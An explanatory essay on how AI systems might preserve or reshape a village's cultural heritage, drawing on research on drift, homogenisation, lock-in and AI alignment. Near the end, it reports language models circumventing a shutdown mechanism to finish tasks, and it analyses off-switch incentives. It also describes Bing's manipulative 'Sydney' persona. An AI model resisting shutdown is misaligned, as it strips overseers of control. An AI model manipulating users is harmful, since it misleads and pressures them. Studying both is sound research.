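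Protecting the original also does not protect the copies that people use. The villagers will hear the custodian's summaries and read its translations much more often than they consult the archive, and another AI system may learn from those summaries.

### Where retelling leads

In the 1930s, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied a similar process in people. He had one person read a story and write it down from memory, then gave that version to a second person, and so on, as in the telephone game. Researchers call this a transmission chain. The stories became shorter and lost whatever the participants found strange.

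In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested six language models. They passed each of 20 human-written texts through 50 retellings, instructing the models either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They then measured the length, difficulty, positivity and rudeness of the results.

They were looking for attractors. An attractor is a state that a repeated process tends towards from many different starting points, as water poured anywhere in a basin ends up at the plughole. To find one, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

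value at the end of a chain = *I* + *s* × value at the start

If *s* is between −1 and 1, running one chain after another brings the value closer to the attractor's position, *I*/(1 − *s*). The attractor's strength is 1 − |*s*|. As an invented example, suppose the value is the number of verses in a song, *I* is 2 and *s* is 0.5. A song of twelve verses would have eight after the first chain, then six, then five. A song of two verses would grow to three, then to three and a half. Both approach the attractor at four verses, which has a strength of 0.5.

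Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but any line with a slope between −1 and 1 counts, so the attractors' strengths are more informative. Attractors were weakest when models had to rephrase the text and strongest when they could continue it as they liked. Of the four properties, rudeness had the strongest attractor and fell almost to zero very quickly. The direction of other changes depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer.

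The result of one retelling was often a poor guide to the result of fifty. Mistral's model looked less toxic than one of Meta's after the first step, but by the ninth Meta's was much less toxic. A council that chose a model as custodian after reading one sample summary could misjudge it in the same way.

Pictures seem to drift further than texts. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected a model that draws pictures from descriptions to one that describes pictures. The two took turns for 100 rounds, each working from the other's latest output. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

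Hintze and colleagues started from 100 very different descriptions and ran each at seven levels of randomness, making 700 runs. The final pictures fell into about twelve groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. They call the result "visual elevator music". The count is approximate, because sorting the runs separately at each level of randomness mostly gave between 15 and 20 groups. The drift also happened with the other combinations they tried, from four picture models and four describing models, and the choice of describing model affected it much more than the choice of picture model. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also found that such loops settle quickly, with successive pictures mostly very similar from the second round onwards.

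A picture of the shrine's procession would probably have ended up in the group of pastoral and village scenes, one of the twelve. After enough rounds, it might still show a village at harvest time, but no longer a specific one.

This is weak evidence about how a supervised custodian would behave. Hintze and colleagues used small, freely available models that were already old in 2025. Each model saw only the latest picture or description, so a lost detail could return only by luck. Nobody checked the results along the way or told the models to keep particular details. A custodian could go back to the original photograph every time, which would keep its errors from building on one another. Zeng's strong model did not need the original when it had a clear instruction and fairly simple material.

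The loops are better evidence of what could happen when nobody oversees the process. For example, a travel website might summarise the custodian's account of the procession, a school worksheet might summarise the website, and an illustrator's software might generate a picture from the worksheet. Nobody planned this chain, and by the end nobody may know there was an original to consult.

People also change what they retell, and the village's song has been changing for centuries without anyone calling it damage. But songs in separate villages change in different ways, because the villagers have different neighbours, jokes and grudges. If every village uses the same few AI models, their songs may become more alike.

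### When people write with AI

Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University looked for this kind of drift in people. In an experiment they published in 2025, 118 people from India and the United States wrote short pieces in English on topics such as their favourite food and festival. The researchers compared pieces written with GPT-4o suggesting how to finish sentences with pieces written without it.

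The AI's suggestions made Indian and American participants' writing more alike, mainly by moving the Indians' writing towards the Americans'. Some suggestions were crude, such as pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. But style changed too, even when people kept their own subjects. An Indian writer might still choose biryani but describe its rich flavours and spices, as if to a foreigner, instead of naming the dish that should be served with it. Indian participants accepted a larger share of the suggestions than Americans did, but also had to correct them more, so they saved less time.

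This experiment is some of the best evidence that AI suggestions can push one culture's writing towards another's, because it compares people who had suggestions with similar people who did not. But it was short and tested only one language, with a model from 2024. It doesn't show whether anyone went on writing differently afterwards, or whether the same would happen in Hindi or Tamil.

Switching to another company's model may not help much if a village dislikes the first one's ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, also from 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues put open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. When they asked 25 of them for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, almost all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. The similarity between different companies' models seems more worrying than the familiar metaphor or the repetition, since people also say that time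 is a river, and a single person asked 50 times would start repeating themselves.

Jiang and colleagues also collected many people's ratings of the same answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and when they did, automatic judges matched their ratings less well. Models trained to produce whatever an automatic judge prefers will tend to lose the answers that some people love and others don't, and much of local culture is like that.

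Other experiments have had different results. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to think of new uses for everyday objects, after showing them ideas from earlier participants and, in some groups, from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI ideas made the collection of ideas more varied, but didn't make each person's ideas more creative. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays with help from a language model or a version of it further trained on human feedback. The version trained on feedback made the essays more alike, but the original model did not do so significantly.

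These results are compatible. Ashkinaze's participants saw a list of ideas and then wrote their own, whereas Agarwal's were offered words in the middle of a sentence, when accepting is easier than thinking of something else. If this difference explains the results, the way a custodian helps matters a great deal. A young singer who needs a verse for a dead neighbour could ask the custodian for a first line, which would probably lead to a good verse. The custodian could instead play recordings of how six older singers had handled other deaths, then leave the singer to write the verse. That would take longer, but it is closer to what Ashkinaze's participants did.

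This is also why sameness is easy to miss. If villagers rated each new verse on its own, every verse could score well even as the verses grew more alike from year to year. To notice this, someone would have to compare the verses with one another, and preferably also with verses from a village that doesn't use the custodian.

### Small languages

An AI system learns a language mostly from text, and very little text is available in a language with a few hundred speakers. For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text online. Anyone can add to it, including people who don't speak the language but have a translation program.

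Translation errors can be passed from one AI program to the next. A program trained on little text in a language translates badly into it. A well-meaning volunteer who cannot recognize the mistakes posts the translations as articles. Developers then train the next program on those articles, and it learns the mistakes. Learners and schoolchildren who read the same articles may conclude that the language is odd or that they know it worse than they do.

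The individual steps are easier to demonstrate than the whole loop is to measure. Bad text certainly gets into training collections. In 2022, before chatbots made it easy to produce more, Julia Kreutzer and colleagues examined 205 single-language collections of web text and found that at least 15 contained nothing usable and many others were mostly poor. But they judged the text, not the models that learned from it. Developers can filter out bad pages if they have somebody who can read them, though for the smallest languages they often don't.

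When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, he found that people who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of it. He deleted most of the articles, but machine translations kept arriving, including one that gave Canada a population of 41. In 2025, at Wehr's request, the Wikimedia committee responsible for language editions agreed to close the edition, partly because AI tools had been producing nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

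Closing the Greenlandic Wikipedia was probably the right way to protect the language, although an AI custodian that counted pages would have recorded a disaster. Greenlandic didn't depend on the website, because it is the official language of Greenland and has more than 50,000 speakers, newspapers, schools and broadcasters. Hardly any Greenlanders had wanted to write for the site. This kind of trouble can also happen without AI. In 2020 it emerged that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia, mostly in English with odd spellings.

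Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers, but its Wikipedia has done much better. People already working to revive the language write the articles, fluent speakers check them, and schools use them. Writers who need a word for something modern can discuss what it should be. The success of such a project seems to depend less on the number of speakers than on whether the people who write the pages can read them and whether any speakers want the pages to exist.

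A community can also use AI in its own preservation work. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings of native speakers and far too few people to transcribe them. In 2018 it ran a competition in which groups of Māori speakers read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used these recordings to build its own speech recognition system. It has refused to give the data to large technology companies. Its licence, based on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori idea of guardianship, allows people to use the data only in ways that benefit Māori.

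Te Hiku's system was useful despite its mistakes because people who knew the language could correct the transcripts against the recordings. The shrine's village could not copy the project exactly, because it has no broadcaster and Te Hiku's 2,500 volunteers outnumber the speakers of its language several times over. But like Te Hiku, it could start with a job that speakers wanted done and keep the recordings in their hands. A custodian that instead began by translating ten thousand encyclopedia articles into the language would produce far more in its first year, but the few people able to check the articles might need the rest of their lives to do it.

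### Loss in the archive and change in the song

A stored recording, text or pattern should match what somebody deposited, and any unintended difference is a loss. A song that people still sing has no such original, so what matters is whether the singers chose the change.

The singers' approval is a good test of a new verse but a bad test of the archive's accuracy, because young singers might accept a corrupted transcript of a verse they had never heard.

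| What goes wrong | What would detect it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian alters a stored recording or text | A checksum, or comparison with a protected original | Counting the files |
| It gives a singer's words to somebody else while sorting them | Comparing each entry with the original, name by name | Reading a few entries to see whether they make sense |
| It softens a rude verse in translation | A speaker who reads both versions | Asking visitors whether the translation reads well |
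| Songs in several villages grow alike | Comparing villages over many years, including some that don't use the custodian | Rating each song separately |
| Bad machine translations fill a small language's website | Fluent speakers reading a random sample | Counting pages or words |

Comparing villages is the least reliable of these. Songs can become more alike because of AI, but also because of radio, better roads or marriages between villages, and people may welcome the change. Villages that refuse an AI custodian probably also differ from the rest in other ways. A fall in variety is a reason to ask the singers what has happened, but it doesn't prove that the custodian caused it. If the custodian has been supplying first lines, it could stop doing so in some villages for a few years to test whether their songs diverge again.

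The hardest cases begin as errors in the record and become part of the living tradition. Suppose the custodian swaps the names of two families while merging files, and the school prints the song from the merged copy. Thirty years later, everyone under forty sings it that way, and one of the families has built a joke around it. The archivist should still correct the file, because it misstates what the earlier singers sang. But this is no reason to correct the current singers, who learned the verse from their teachers and have made it their own.

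## Should a far more capable AI steward keep culture as it is or help it develop?

The shrine's custodian looks after one village, but an AI steward might one day do most of the work of remembering, making and selecting a whole country's culture, including writing songs and choosing which ones children hear. Even if it did this very well, its makers would have to tell it what to aim for. They could ask it to keep the culture people already have, to move culture towards what people would want if they thought harder, or to leave such changes to people even when it could make better ones itself.

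### Keeping what exists

A capable steward could probably write a harvest song that most of the villagers would prefer to their own after a few hearings. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gives reasons for turning it down. He defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He thought that people who keep a valuable thing only until something slightly better comes along are not giving it its due.

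Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* sets out Cohen's three grounds for the bias. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of good it contains. They can also value it because of its relation to them, as a woman might value the verse her mother added. The third ground, which Cohen treats more briefly, is that people should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to shape. This third ground would restrain a powerful steward most, since a system able to redesign any custom could find something to improve in all of them.

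A large enough improvement can outweigh the bias, so how much it protects depends on how quickly improvements arrive. Suppose the village will replace its song only with one that is at least 50 per cent better, and the best song the steward can write improves by 1 per cent a year. The village would then change songs about every 41 years. At 10 per cent a year, it would change them every five years, and hardly any children would grow up with the song their parents knew. Cohen proposed no such threshold, and may well have doubted that anyone could compare songs so exactly. But any fixed bias will protect old things less as the steward gets better at making new ones.

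The main philosophical challenge comes from consequentialists, who think people should do whatever brings about the most good. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that they can explain many of Cohen's cases without any bias by counting a thing's history as part of its value. A new song has no history, so it may not be better than an old one. The two views would still differ on whether a steward should end one old tradition to free up time and money for ten new ones, each of which would have just as long a history in three centuries. Adding up the value favours the ten. Sass allows that there may seem to be a stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to bring about more of them, and most people would probably agree.

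Cohen, a socialist, wanted to keep what is valuable, and a custom can be old without being valuable, so none of this is a reason to keep every custom. If only landowners' sons may sing at the harvest, the village could drop that rule without losing anything valuable.

Some valuable things, however, depend on an injustice. For about three centuries, Italian choirs and opera houses employed castrati, singers castrated as boys to keep their voices high. Handel wrote leading roles for them. Women and countertenors now sing those roles, but nobody has found another way to produce quite the same sound. The Vatican stopped recruiting castrati at the start of the twentieth century, and Alessandro Moreschi, one of the last, made a few recordings in 1902 and 1904. Ending the practice was plainly right, even though it meant losing that sound.

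Cohen's view permits that judgement, because other reasons can outweigh the bias. But it doesn't help a steward recognise an injustice that most people around it still accept, as opera audiences accepted one in 1750. The view also gives the singers a reason to keep their own song, but that isn't permission for a steward to keep it for them against their wishes.

### What people would want on reflection

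In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his instruction without giving him what he wants.

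A steward would have to predict much more than a choice between boxes, and Yudkowsky describes three things that make this harder. Spread means that the prediction has many possible outcomes. For example, which tune the villagers will prefer in fifty years may depend on who happens to have children. Muddle means that people's wishes contradict one another, as when villagers complain if the song changes and are bored if it doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to people as they are now. They might agree at once to restore a forgotten verse, but not understand at all a song that their much wiser selves would love.

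Yudkowsky's remedy is a cautious system that leaves options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. It should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Later in the same essay, he no longer treats the rules about agreement as requirements, only as features that people might choose for themselves afterwards, because he had come to worry that requiring too much agreement would make the programmers' first mistakes hard to correct.

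The proposal deals with unjust traditions better than Cohen's bias does. Yudkowsky wants the system to look for practices that seem normal now but that people would later regard as crimes, as happened with slavery. He also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He suggests that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A steward that showed people the predicted future and cancelled whatever shocked them would therefore prevent some moral progress. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to review the predicted outcome and allow or stop it, but leaves open whether this is necessary.

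A steward that followed Yudkowsky's proposal would have something in common with Viollet-le-Duc, who restored buildings to a complete state that may never have existed, though Yudkowsky doesn't make this comparison himself. Both work from incomplete and inconsistent evidence of what people were aiming at. Viollet-le-Duc's warning about reasoning from a false assumption would also apply to the steward, for example if it wrongly decided that the villagers would regret their rude verse about their neighbours.

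The comparison fails in one important way, because the masons who built a medieval cathedral cannot object to how a restorer finishes it, but living villagers can listen to the steward's improved song and say they hate it. If they like it, that is some evidence that the steward understood them.

How much protection this gives depends on which objections count. Yudkowsky's system would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it, but those are the wishes it predicts people would come to have. In everyday life, he says, Fred's disagreement settles the matter once Fred has heard the argument. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which might give more weight to the regret it predicts than to what people say now. The villagers' actual refusal could then count for little.

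The everyday rule seems better for songs, because a village that wrongly refuses an improvement loses little and can change its mind next year. The rule is much less attractive when refusing a change means continuing to castrate boys, because the people who refuse are not the ones who suffer. A steward could reasonably argue hard against cruelty while leaving matters of taste alone.

Approval can also mislead, because a steward that sang its own version of a song to every child from birth could lead them to approve of that version as well as recognize it.

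### Leaving the changes to people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which also appeared as a conference paper called *Position*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Their argument covers economies, states and culture, all of which have served people partly because they needed people in order to work. For culture, it goes roughly like this:

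1. People now make, choose and pass on most culture. A custom that badly harms those who keep it tends to lose them, so culture has to suit people at least moderately well.
2. AI systems learn to produce songs, stories and advice more cheaply, and people take more of these from them.
3. AI systems also choose more of what people see and hear. As companions and tutors, they become the partners with whom people work out what they think.
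4. Ideas can then spread because they suit the AI systems, or the targets those systems pursue, even if they are bad for people. They may also change too fast for people to learn which ones do harm.
5. The new culture forms the next generation's tastes, which makes it easier to hand over still more.

None of these steps requires a hostile AI system, and every village might receive exactly the song it asked for. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

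Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that culture is the most dangerous of the three areas because its loss is hard to notice. A change in someone's tastes is less obvious to them than being unable to find work, because they now want different things. Sahoo's small-scale example of the process is "Sydney", an emotional and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users coaxed it out and journalists wrote about it. Their articles were likely to become training text for later models, and researchers found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave similarly. The example is less worrying than Sahoo suggests, since much of the spreading was done by people who found Sydney fascinating, but it does show how a pattern can pass from one AI system to others without anyone planning it.

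To make the loss visible, Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture. It is a weighted average of four figures:

- the share of widely consumed works that people mainly made;
- the share of decisions about what to distribute that people took;
- how far people take part in culture with one another, as opposed to with AI systems;
- how varied AI output is compared with what people in that place produce.

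Like a total mark for authenticity, this average could hide a collapse in one figure. With equal weights, a country scoring 90, 20, 80 and 90 has the same index, 70, as one scoring 70 on everything, even though AI systems choose nearly everything people hear in the first country. Sahoo therefore wants a review whenever any single figure falls too far within a year. But a slow decline might not trigger a review. If the limit were five points a year, a figure losing four points a year would fall from 90 to 10 in twenty years without one. Sahoo also proposes fixed warning levels, which would catch this if people set them before they got used to the decline.

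### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios portray people as too passive, because in them each change makes the next one worse and hardly anybody resists. But English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules for the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a future that branches seems more likely to Jedlička than a global and permanent loss of control. That future is not especially comforting, because it involves serious conflict between people who depend on AI and people whom AI has pushed aside.

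The argument is also most convincing for losses that people can see. The textile workers knew what the machines were doing to their livelihoods, but a child who has never heard the village singing can't miss it. Sahoo probably overstates how hard cultural loss is to notice, though, since old people remember what things were like and usually talk about it. People in a village could still notice the loss for perhaps a few decades.

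Some AI researchers argue instead that a capable and loyal AI adviser could warn each person where things were heading and explain how to avoid it. On this view, if people drifted into a future they hated, their advisers must not have been loyal. This is partly right, since a custodian could easily tell the council that no child had written a verse for three years. But parents may want their children to learn the song and also want a quiet evening at home. An adviser that served whichever wish they expressed that night could be perfectly obedient while the singing stopped. If it urged them to go out and sing instead, it would be deciding which wish was the real one, which is the difficulty with extrapolating what people want.

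Other critics expect power to end up with a few people rather than nobody, such as the owners of AI companies or the rulers of states. The village would then have somebody to blame. This view is partly compatible with the original argument, since Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and so make it harder for people to organise against them.

Competition could make the drift harder to resist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers a scenario in which teams of people and AI systems work faster or better than people alone but express people's values less faithfully. Such teams could still win most of the culturally important work. A singer who insisted on writing every verse unaided to keep her integrity might lose her audience.

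### The lock-in hypothesis

A culture can also stop developing even while people keep taking part in it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that AI models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn them again from people who are now more confident in them. Over time, this could make beliefs less varied and entrench false ones.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and a group of people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps making slightly inaccurate measurements of it. The AI system combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. People mistakenly treat the announcement as independent evidence, when it already includes what they told the AI system, so they count their own opinions twice and pass on the inflated confidence.

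Whether this matters depends on a single number:

r = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

N − 1 is the number of people. λ₁ (lambda one) is the weight the AI system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI system's belief. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

The critical value of r is 1 because the group counts each measurement repeatedly, and r is the factor by which its weight changes each time. A measurement reaches the AI system with weight λ₁ and then goes out to N − 1 people with weight λ₂ each, so the group counts it again with a total weight of r. The next trip through the AI system adds r², the one after that r³, and so on. If r is 0.5, the group counts the measurement twice in total, and if r is 0.9, ten times. This makes people overconfident, but new measurements eventually correct them. If r is above 1, each trip adds more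 than the last, and random errors in the first few measurements outweigh everything people observe later. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, the group approached the right answer when r was 0.9 and settled on a wrong one every time when r was 1.1.

The threshold is fairly low. If the shrine's village has 300 speakers and the two weights are equal, any weight above about 0.058 exceeds it. But people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and the researchers note that fact-checking and sources of knowledge independent of people would also work against lock-in. Under the same mathematics, villagers who only repeated one another's stories could become certain of something false without an AI system. An AI system makes this easier because everybody consults the same source and may take it for an impartial outsider.

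The model applies directly to questions with a right answer, such as how people sang the third verse in 1950. If the custodian's first guess came from two confused singers, the whole village might soon remember the verse that way. A recording from before the custodian arrived would help a great deal, because the custodian could not have influenced it. No measurement could show which verse the village ought to sing now, so lock-in on that question would reduce variety but would not necessarily be a mistake.

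Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and an authority that summarised those opinions for them. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of the range. This shows that the loop can work through ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people, since the same model played everybody and was told how far to trust the authority.

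The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers sorted the ideas in people's messages into a tree of related clusters. They measured variety by picking pairs of ideas and finding the size of the smallest cluster that contained both. The researchers were mainly interested in ideas about morality, politics or religion. The variety of these ideas fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.

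The evidence was clearer when Qiu and colleagues looked at the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches they could test. A gradual change in users or topics would be unlikely to produce a sudden bend on those days. But when the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. People may also have started using a new version for different jobs. The data are about what people brought up, which can narrow without their beliefs changing, and a year is too short to show that anything has become hard to reverse. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

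### Would a perfectly kept culture still be theirs?

Suppose a steward avoids all these failures. It keeps every old song, performs each one beautifully in the right season, and adds verses that the villagers love, but the villagers themselves have stopped singing because they no longer need to.

There is a good case that the culture would still belong to the villagers. Most people already make very little of the culture they call their own. A villager who cannot sing and did not help build the shrine may still know every verse, cry at the one about his brother, and feel at home nowhere else. Cohen holds that one reason to value a thing is its special relation to a person, and growing up with a song surely creates such a relation. Relying on others does not always mean losing power. *Who's in Charge?* treats deference to an AI system as harmful only when it distorts what people believe, value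 or do, and the villagers may understand their arrangement perfectly well. It would also be odd to tell people who would rather listen that they must sing for the sake of their culture.

But the man who cannot sing can ask the singers among his neighbours to put his brother's verse back, and his daughter can join them. If nobody in the village could sing or write a verse, the villagers would be more like heirs whose trustees run the family house very well but never consult them. They could enjoy their culture but could change it only by asking the steward.

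Kulveit and colleagues value participation mainly as a safeguard, because a culture that needs people has to keep suiting them. If a steward could be relied on to serve people without that pressure, the safeguard would be unnecessary. Anyone who still objected to a culture that didn't need people would have to think that participation itself helps make the culture worth having. This is plausible for a harvest song. If loudspeakers played it every year to an empty square, the song would survive but the custom would have ended. If people gathered to listen, the village would still have a festival but would have lost its tradition of singing at it.

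To keep that tradition, the village needs enough people who could take over from the steward at the next harvest and change the song if they wanted to. Not everybody has to sing, but these people would lose that ability without practice, so some of them would have to keep singing in public, probably less well than the steward.

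## How can a preservation instruction leave people able to correct it?

Even a careful writer will get some of the shrine's instruction wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why by comparing an AI system's objective to a contract. A complete contract would state a hired worker's duties and pay in every situation that could arise. Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that people can hardly ever write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

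Some gaps are accidents, because nobody can think of everything, and others save the work of writing down every possibility. Some things are also hard to define. The council can count new posts, but it couldn't define a good verse precisely enough for a court to enforce or for an engineer to turn into a reward. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide. They should probably leave many such gaps in a preservation instruction, as long as they state who will fill them.

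Contracts work fairly well because they have implied terms. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase the contract never mentioned, because she knows people would blame her for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems need a similar ability to predict what a community would judge wrong. They don't recommend programming in one community's norms, because the right answer varies too much. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, breaking the vase may be fine. But if the vase is sacred, the injured people may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make their recovery less likely.

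Today's language models can often supply such terms, but the villagers have not agreed whether to repaint the mural, so the models have no settled judgement to predict.

Economists have found that when a reward for something measurable draws effort away from something that can't be measured, it can be better to weaken the reward. For example, a school might pay teachers a fixed salary so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving to raise test scores. By the same reasoning, the council should avoid rewarding the custodian for each square metre of surviving paint, even if it can measure the paint perfectly.

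### When does a custodian have a reason to ask?

Engineers can give an AI system a reason to consult people by making it uncertain about what those people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. If the person judges well, waiting is never worse than acting at once, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

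Suppose the custodian is considering having the mural repainted. This would be worth 10 to the village if it is what the villagers really want and −10 if it isn't, and the custodian is 60 per cent sure that it is. Its options are worth:

- repaint without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- do nothing: 0
- ask, and repaint only if the villagers agree: 0.6 × 10 = 6

Asking is worth 4 more than acting. But if the custodian is 95 per cent sure, asking is worth only 0.5 more (9.5 against 9), so even a small drawback, such as taking up an evening of the council's time, could make acting the better choice.

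The calculation so far assumes that the villagers never make mistakes. Let *p* be the custodian's confidence in its plan, at least one half, and *q* the probability that the villagers give the answer best for them. Asking is then worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1) and acting 10(2*p* − 1), so the advantage of asking is 10(*q* − *p*). The custodian gains by asking only if it rates the villagers' judgement above its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. A custodian that badly underestimated the council's judgement would stop consulting it for the same reason.

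Asking is also pointless when the answer doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. If a council has approved everything for twenty years, the custodian learns nothing from another approval. If the last singers have died, there may be nobody to ask about the song.

People can also seem less reliable than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that someone forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the system, because she may choose differently on another day. A villager made to say whether the mural or the carpenters' custom matters more might change her answer between spring and autumn. The custodian should therefore accept "we can't choose" as an answer.

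*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a system like this is uncertain about which preferences a person has but assumes they form one consistent set. If some values have no common scale, no number of questions will reveal how the villagers weigh them, which is a good reason not to treat their answers as measurements of such a set. But the villagers can refuse a particular plan without having a consistent ranking of everything they value.

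*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also leaves open what happens when a person and a system interact repeatedly, which matters for a custodian that would consult the same people for decades.

An incentive to ask is therefore too fragile to be the village's only protection, and for some acts the custodian should need consent no matter how sure it is. Benavoli and colleagues suggest expressing this mathematically by giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain on the task could outweigh it. A villager's refusal could have the same priority over a repainting, however beautiful the result would be.

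Writing the priority down may not be enough. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over a user's messages. Newer models may behave better, but it would still be sensible for the village's bank to require a villager's signature before paying a painter.

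### The Burra Charter, step by step

Conservators have long had to make decisions with incomplete instructions. *The Burra Charter* (2013), which Australia ICOMOS first adopted in 1979, sets out one of their best-known procedures, in which people work out why a place matters, then decide on a policy, and only then act.

To understand a place's significance, people study the physical, written and oral evidence. They should disturb the place as little as possible, and those with ties to it should have a chance to take part. They then write a statement, with supporting evidence, that covers every kind of value without unduly emphasizing one. For the shrine, the statement would include the old paint, the renewals, the song and the prayers.

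The policy accounts for practical matters such as money, the owner's needs and the building's condition, and people may need to compare several options before they write it. Keeping this stage separate from deciding what matters is useful because villagers who can't afford a conservator might otherwise persuade themselves that the paint never mattered.

When people act on the policy, they first assess each proposed change, including small changes that add up. They record the place before and after the work, name whoever is responsible for each decision, and keep a log of new evidence and further decisions. The records go into a permanent archive, which is public unless security, privacy or custom requires otherwise. People then monitor the results and periodically review both the statement and the policy. They may restart the process if they learn something new.

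The Charter also calls for keeping a place in its existing state and slowing its decay when people don't yet know enough to set a policy. This is a sensible temporary rule for the mural, but applying it to the song would repeat the mistake of the starting-state baseline.

Mackay's *Values-Based Management and the Burra Charter* shows how much the statement of significance can change the outcome. Luna Park is a 1930s amusement park beside Sydney Harbour with a giant laughing face at its entrance. By the 1990s some of its buildings were in poor condition and contained asbestos, so builders completely rebuilt the main ones, including the face. Very little of the park now dates from before the 1990s, but its value lay mainly in its design, its use and the memories of people who had gone there as children. Its managers can also bring in new rides, because an amusement park without them would soon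 close. But a similar statement could excuse rebuilding almost anything, so it matters a great deal who writes it.

### Whose answer counts?

Some critics of the Burra Charter think experts have too much power over the process. Mackay reports that they draw on Laurajane Smith's critique of official heritage language, or "authorized heritage discourse". For example, if a village meeting begins with a conservator's list of important surfaces, the song may never come up. Mackay replies that such criticism is usually academic and not always based on how people use the Charter, and that professionals have been shifting from the role of expert to facilitator. But a facilitator who sets the agenda and writes the minutes still has a good deal of power, and an AI custodian could easily end up doing both at every meeting. Experts should have the last word on whether a resin will ever come out of the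 plaster, because a vote can't change that, but not on whether the plaster matters more than the carpenters' custom.

Xanthaki (2025), the United Nations Special Rapporteur (an independent expert) on cultural rights, argues in *Digitalization of cultural heritage* that the "source communities" who keep a tradition alive should have the first say. Following a predecessor, Xanthaki distinguishes these communities from people who consider the heritage part of their lives but don't maintain it, from scientists and artists, and from the general public. Indigenous peoples have a right to free, prior and informed consent, meaning that others must seek their agreement before work begins. Everyone else has a right to take part effectively in decisions about their own heritage. Xanthaki warns that in practice consultation often becomes a formality in which officials and academics drown out the community.

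The Nara Document already placed responsibility for heritage first with the community that created it, and this principle is becoming more explicit. In January 2025, a symposium in Japan adopted a declaration that brings Indigenous peoples and their rights into the World Heritage idea of authenticity for the first time, according to *Critical reflections on the development of the Gunma Declaration on Heritage Ecosystems*.

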